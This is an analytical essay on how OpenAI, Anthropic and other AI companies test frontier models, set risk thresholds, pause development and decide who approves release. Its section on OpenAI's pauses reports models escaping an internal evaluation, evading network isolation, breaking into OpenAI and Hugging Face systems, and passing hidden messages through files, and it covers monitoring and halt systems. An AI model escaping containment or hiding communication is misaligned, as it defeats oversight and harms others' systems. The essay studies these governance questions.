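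In the first case each failure is small, and the team can learn what to fix from 50 of them. In the second a single failure may be catastrophic and may come without warning. If the company waits for evidence of imminent danger, as Brundage feared OpenAI would, that evidence probably won't arrive in time. The company has to look for the ability before release, with whatever tests it has. Many real problems fall between these two cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update that flattered its users, but flattery is harder to notice than a missing file.

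OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It suggests giving such a model only to trusted users, or keeping the AI in-house and releasing tools and technologies it has developed. Restricting access partly restores the missing conditions, because the company knows who its few users are, can watch them more closely and can cut them off. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, objected that gradual releases may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

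### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarizes the findings. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for newer models, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this reckless and thought the company should be growing more cautious. Some researchers inside OpenAI also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also contrasts months with days. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

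The figures may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and a model that differs less from its predecessor needs fewer new tests. Automated tests also finish much faster than people do, so a week of testing could cover more in 2025 than in 2023. But human testers looking for ways to misuse a model need time to learn how it behaves, and automation doesn't help much with that. The charge about biological weapons is more worrying, because a company can't correct that kind of risk after release.

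Newer models may need more testing time than older ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists problems that are hard to bring out in a short testing period, including those that involve many copies of a model working together, very long tasks, or memory. If a model can work on one task for three days, a tester with a week only has time to watch it finish, fix a fault and watch one more run.

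By 2026 the concern had widened to models the public never sees. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies often use new models internally before safeguards are in place. A test scheduled just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from that use. Anthropic seems to accept the point in principle. Its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

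### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, which speeds up decisions as well as the work. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. OpenAI interrupted some of its work that year as part of the effort it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

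Anthropic followed in November with two delays, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). One postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the earlier pace had left a lot of security work undone.

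*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose almost half its lead in that time. If it tested a model for six months, as long as GPT-4's testers had, it would fall three months behind. This helps explain why testing periods shrank even at companies whose founders say they care about safety.

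The other delay is a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after a new frontier model is ready before using it to help build the next ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The Straits Times sees the difference between the two periods as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

A stricter proposal, from annawang, would ban all internal use of a new model except safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The company would first send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that it couldn't test one version and use another. Lawmakers would set the minimum wait, and the auditor could allow earlier use only in an emergency. Neither a founder in a hurry nor a team with a launch date could shorten the wait, but the company could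 still spend it on poor tests.

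## The steps before a model is released, and who signs

After a company tests a model, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to go ahead. Safety frameworks describe how companies make that decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many frameworks share, such as a timetable for evaluations, conditions for halting development, and plans for oversight inside and outside the company. OpenAI's Astra is a useful example because in September 2026 it became the first model that OpenAI placed at its framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

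### One model through OpenAI's framework

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be one that people couldn't already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

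People make all of these choices. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the description of each threat. A lower threshold for severe harm would cover more dangers, and OpenAI uses one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, as well as harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

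OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI sets this wording before it tests the model, which limits what it can argue afterwards. But people still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

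OpenAI next runs a set of automated evaluations, after deciding what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule out the danger, but a high score doesn't prove that it is real, so OpenAI also considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators. The company treats any one result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out than the testers did. People then reach the final conclusion, which OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence."

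Astra's early results were ambiguous in this way. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It began treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and kept testing. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Brundage had feared that OpenAI would demand overwhelming evidence of danger before acting, but in this case it acted while it was still uncertain.

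Once OpenAI has settled on a model's level, its framework sets out what the company must do. A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

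OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted only the work that fell short of the new controls. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold while others ran. The rule sounds absolute but allows this because OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt. An outside body might have set a stricter one. But engineers can't develop and test safeguards for a model without running it, and OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in the queue to resume.

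The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. The company also has to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that view. For example, it might accept a model's cyber abilities because its filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse, and add that the risk would no longer be acceptable if someone found a reliable way round them. Writing this down makes the judgement easier to check later, though the people signing still choose what to write.

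Finally, OpenAI publishes a system card and documents its assessment in a separate report for regulators. Every six months it considers whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. It may skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is at least about as safe as before, or if a more capable one is due within a month. A company that releases stronger models every few weeks could use that last exception often.

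### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has treated most of them as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, says the company can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy asks developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than to reach a particular score.

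Some of Anthropic's thresholds contain numbers. The company considers AI research automated if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has reached, or is about to reach, double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

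Even this threshold requires a lot of judgment, since someone has to choose the normal pace and estimate how much of the change comes from automation. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic has specified that it isn't met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress.

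The weapons thresholds are mostly defined in words rather than numbers. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this second threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. No test directly measures whether a model can replace one, so experts have to infer it.

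The approval procedure for a Risk Report has a clear order:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead.
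4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the trust therefore normally learn of the decision after the two officials have made it. But if a report relies heavily on competitors' risk, the board and the trust must both approve it first.

Someone has to decide when that argument is important enough to need their approval. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and so makes this decision, despite being one of the two people who would lose the final say. The board could object when it reads the report, but the model might already be in use by then.

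Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so many models come out between them. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis. The officer also approves individual decisions about development and release.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The policy describes the officer only as a designated member of staff and doesn't require independence from the founders. As long as Kaplan holds the post, both signers are founders, who also share control of the Class F votes. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two signers.

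A founder has some advantages in this job. Kaplan understands the technology, and Amodei would find it harder to ignore or dismiss him than a recently hired compliance manager. But two people who started a company together are likely to share assumptions about what it should risk, and both would suffer if it fell behind. If the purpose of a second signature is to catch what the chief executive misses, someone with a different background would probably do it better.

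Staff provide another check. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, and anyone at Anthropic can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. Reporting helps if the officer breaks a rule, but it's less useful if the officer makes a poor judgement that the rules allow.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

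Google DeepMind and Meta also describe their thresholds mainly in words. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before a public release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a release or require more tests or safeguards. Meta's rule was to withhold a model if its remaining risk was high and to stop developing it if the risk was critical.

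xAI has used numbers more directly. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a system that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for instance about biological weapons. The system also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the tests could check these limits, which is a real advantage over words like "significant".

But the limit on restricted questions measures how well the safeguards work and gives little information about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A model that lied 49% of the time under pressure in the test would still pass the honesty limit. A numerical threshold can remove discretion on the day of the decision and still be a poor measure of danger, because people chose the test and the passing score.

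### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at the AI-risk organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which scores twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores comes with the researchers' reasoning and the passages they relied on.

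Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the group's best existing practice on every criterion.

The difference was largest in governance, where a company that combined the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness. The researchers suggest that AI companies could copy many of these practices from other industries, whereas analysing the risks of advanced AI may need methods that people are still developing.

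Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. An outsider reading such a framework can't predict what the company will do, or show afterwards that it broke a promise.

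The scores have important limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. The researchers assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company that ignores its own detailed policy could outscore a careful one that publishes little. The researchers also checked mainly whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Anthropic's 75% is for describing the officer's post, so it doesn't show whether the person in it would ever refuse the chief executive.

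Scoring also involves judgement, and the study takes its standard from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write both. Someone who doubts that AI companies should work like nuclear operators would choose other criteria. The scores are a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the ranking may have changed. The finding that commitments are vague depends less on the weights, because anyone can check the wording.

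### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of Astra's test results, but also because its models had escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July. They got round the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never planned to release. The most detailed account here is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, left each other messages in files on an internal software service, and also used the service to reach the internet. Constantin adds that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for these tests, so the escape isn't good evidence of how a public model would behave.

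OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then checked each job before restarting it. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported that the security work had caused great cost and delays to its research, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

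A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent being trained found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

These pauses are evidence that a founder-led company will make real sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence that its thresholds work, because the escapes alarmed OpenAI as much as any score did. Monitoring found the September escape while it was still happening, which a pre-release test wouldn't have done.

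### Safety cases and earlier reviews

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make in a safety case for AI: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. After OpenAI declared Astra's cyber skills Critical, it could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability. It had to rely on its safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are both harder to establish than a low test score.

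The people who sign a safety case must explain how the evidence supports their conclusion, so that a critic can challenge a particular step. A safety case doesn't specify who judges the argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

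OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out when reviews should happen. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Research can involve more computing than ordinary use. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

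Letting staff use a model makes it much riskier, because it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have acted. For a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, reviews alerts from the period when only staff used the model, and publishes a system card. Outside testers also examine its most capable models.

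The review before staff can use a model addresses part of Chan and Manning's complaint about internal use, and it lets reviewers object before a public launch date is close. But according to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, under the board committee's oversight, which is weaker than requiring the group to check every time.

### Who can stop a model, and who can restart it

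OpenAI has made it easier to stop a model during research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system marks the job, and the computers running the model check for that mark and refuse the job's next request for output. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), says monitoring software can either raise an alert or pause a job itself, depending on the risk. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs stop by default.

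People can stop a job too. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. They can do this without proving that anything dangerous is happening or getting Altman's permission.

In the September escape, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the teams missed it by a wide margin. Control Room shortens the time between a decision and the stop, but not the time a person takes to decide. Automatic stops don't require that decision, and OpenAI now uses them when monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

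OpenAI has said less about who can lift a halt. Its August statement describes checking jobs one by one against the new security requirements but does not name anyone who had to approve a restart.

| What stops | Who can order it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| One research job at OpenAI | Monitoring software, or the safety, security and research teams | The August statement names nobody |
| Training of OpenAI's top models | The company's leadership | Presumably the leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
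| A public release by OpenAI | The leadership or the Safety and Security Committee | Presumably whoever ordered the halt |
| Development or release at Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with approval from the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risk |

It makes sense to let many people stop a job but only a few restart it. A false alarm may waste some hours of computing time, while ignoring a real one could let a model get into someone else's systems again. But if an executive with a launch date can restart a training run the day after an engineer stops it, without giving a written reason, the engineer has only delayed the decision. OpenAI already requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, and it could also require a signed one whenever someone lifts a halt.

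## When tests stop giving answers and staff judgement takes over

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while the model still fails the test. Once models pass nearly every task, the test is saturated, meaning its scores are too high to show whether a model is below a threshold.

A company might use 50 short programming problems to test whether a model could replace a junior researcher. If the model solves only ten, it clearly isn't ready, but if it solves 48, it might be ready or it might still fail at a project that lasts a month. The company can write harder problems, but that takes experts' time, and its next model may be only a few months away.

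Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. Passing those tests didn't make a strong case that the risk was high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

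The same thing happened in AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models had saturated most of its automated tests. It concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff.

### The survey of 16 staff

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a grade Anthropic calls L4. Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The lowest estimate they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

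Someone who put the chance at 1% therefore had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that every one of them considered the outcome unlikely.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and later reported that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its February Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic did disclose the five original answers in the model's system card, and warned that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

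Asking people what they meant is reasonable, since an answer about the wrong threshold is useless, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. The corrections could therefore only make the model look safer. If one of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

The three months ended in May, and the staff who answered "unlikely" seem to have been right. Ben Kuhn's advice to make predictions explicit and check them later would have suited this survey, but an answer covering anything from 0% to 50% is hard to score. If Anthropic had asked for percentages, it would now know which staff forecast well and could give their answers more weight next time.

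In case its judgement was wrong, Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard for models above the threshold. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 explains that the company didn't want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible."

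That report also relied on subjective assessments. Anthropic argued in part that its training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, but it had no crisp definition of "narrow". It therefore gave an earlier model, Opus 4.5, information about each training environment and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how much the environment might encourage power-seeking or similar aims. No score was above 18. Anthropic described this as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition. The exercise may have caught an environment that people had overlooked, but the scores are still subjective, and they came from a model closely related to the one under review.

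### METR's verdict on the survey

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined the February Risk Report at Anthropic's invitation. It saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May, grading each problem as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical problems, meaning none serious enough to make it reject the report's conclusion.

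METR considered the lack of lower answers a significant problem, because the survey was compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%. It also doubted that the staff could judge the matter accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work, and it thought guessing the limits of a model after only brief use would be especially hard.

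The argument around the survey had two other significant problems. First, Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but progress might accelerate enough to be dangerous even if people still chose the direction of research and models did the rest, running every experiment and analysing the results. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence.

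METR classed the sample size, the wording and the follow-up as minor problems. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either phrase could have nudged them towards answers that made the model look less capable. METR thought employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it had seen only summaries of what they said.

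Anthropic also wrongly counted one of the five among those who thought the model fell short, though that person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR proposed the more accurate summary that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR wrote a second review that assumed the correction, but METR (2026) recommends the original, which assesses the report as METR received it.

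METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of outside evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from those months of public use when it decided to release the model, so the review supports the conclusion better than the decision to release. The review also came late. METR began its formal review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April, by which time Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

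METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could make these changes with little effort. METR also suggested tracking measures such as the efficiency of algorithms over time, which would take more work but depend less on anyone's impressions.

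Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It did not do so or remove any text, and it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and wanted future terms to cover only confidential information. Anthropic still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October.

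### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

Soon after the survey, Anthropic dropped the threshold the survey had asked about. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and changed much more than the threshold.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply the safeguards for that level. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and release. The rules were meant to work without anyone having to decide under pressure whether a pause was justified.

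The promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace it through the policy's footnotes. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

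Anthropic also began to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also removed a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set the size of one. These are good technical reasons, but the changes also gave the company more room for judgement 16 months before it withdrew the promise to pause.

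The threshold for AI research changed repeatedly:

| Version | Threshold for AI research | What reaching it called for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None specific to AI research | Not applicable |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Stronger safeguards, and at the lower threshold a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
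| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in a single year | Work towards published goals, and outside review if Anthropic redacts important parts of its Risk Report |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacement of all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to automation | The same as in version 3.0 |

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that its competitors would keep going if it paused alone. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But Anthropic found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that it couldn't make a strong case to outsiders while it was uncertain itself. The US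 government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its strictest security level for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have written easier requirements and met them, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

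Another reason was that the company benefited under the old policy from not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose the evidence on a model is evenly balanced. If the company declares the threshold crossed, it may have to stop work for a year. If it declares the evidence inconclusive, it can carry on. People whose jobs and shares depend on the decision can sincerely find the second answer more reasonable. Respondents to the staff survey were under the same pressure, since they all worked for the company that might have to stop.

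Anthropic replaced the pause with Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and a public list of safety goals that it can miss without breaking a promise. It kept some conditional commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Both conditions depend on detailed knowledge of other companies, which Anthropic admits it often won't have.

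### Was the new policy more honest or just weaker?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have required a sacrifice, which would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and breaking the promise to pause would have brought heavy criticism. A Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then defends the release won't cause the same alarm.

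But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they compare three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger from competitors. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer to leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard, and that no other leading AI company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead.

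Their comparison assumes that Anthropic wouldn't have paused. The change looks much worse to someone who believed the promise. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think the commitment was binding and never corrected them. Anthropic didn't strictly break its word, since the exception was already in the text, but its reputation had benefited from the stronger reading. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. Another worry is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework," because it both sets its goals and judges its progress.

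They argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that would stop everyone. They suggest it could also have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

In November 2026, after it had dropped the promise, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. As far as the company has said, no threshold required this. The delay is some evidence that a founder-led company can be careful without a rule. But an outsider couldn't have predicted it from the policy, and would have had no basis in the policy to object if Amodei had chosen three weeks instead.

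In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count. That would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but a company that corrects a threshold just as its models approach it can't easily prove that it wasn't trying to avoid the limit.

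### Measuring a doubling

The new threshold for AI research was supposed to be something Anthropic could measure. Version 3.0 set it at making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The company changed the definition in April and again in July, when it published version 3.4.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns ninefold yearly growth in effective computing power into 81-fold growth. The same calculation gives 27-fold growth at 1.5 times the normal pace (9 to the power of 1.5) and about 65-fold growth at 1.9 times. The small difference between 1.9 and 2 times the normal pace therefore reduces a year's growth by a fifth.

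Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. The second baseline stops a company from claiming a doubling by comparing against an unusually slow period, or from treating one good year as normal. Progress also has to look likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

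Doubling each researcher's productivity may speed up progress by much less than a factor of two. If AI lets a researcher prepare twice as many experiments but the company doesn't add computers to run them, the extra experiments wait in a queue.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate. AI then doubles that, restoring the old rate. AI is now responsible for half the company's progress, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research ever faster, and a steady pace doesn't suggest that. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it also means a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without reaching this part of the threshold.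 Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

Anthropic still has some incentive to avoid declaring the threshold crossed. Once it does, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has removed important information, and its conditional promises to delay begin to apply. These requirements are much less burdensome than a pause, so the incentive should be weaker than before.

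### How Anthropic has judged its newer models

Anthropic tracks the pace with an index that METR calls AECI, the company's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many tests, so it can keep rising after models have saturated the easier ones. It doesn't show why the pace has changed, which was what mattered for Mythos Preview in April. The model's gains exceeded the earlier trend, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card. Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by human researchers and concluded that the threshold didn't apply.

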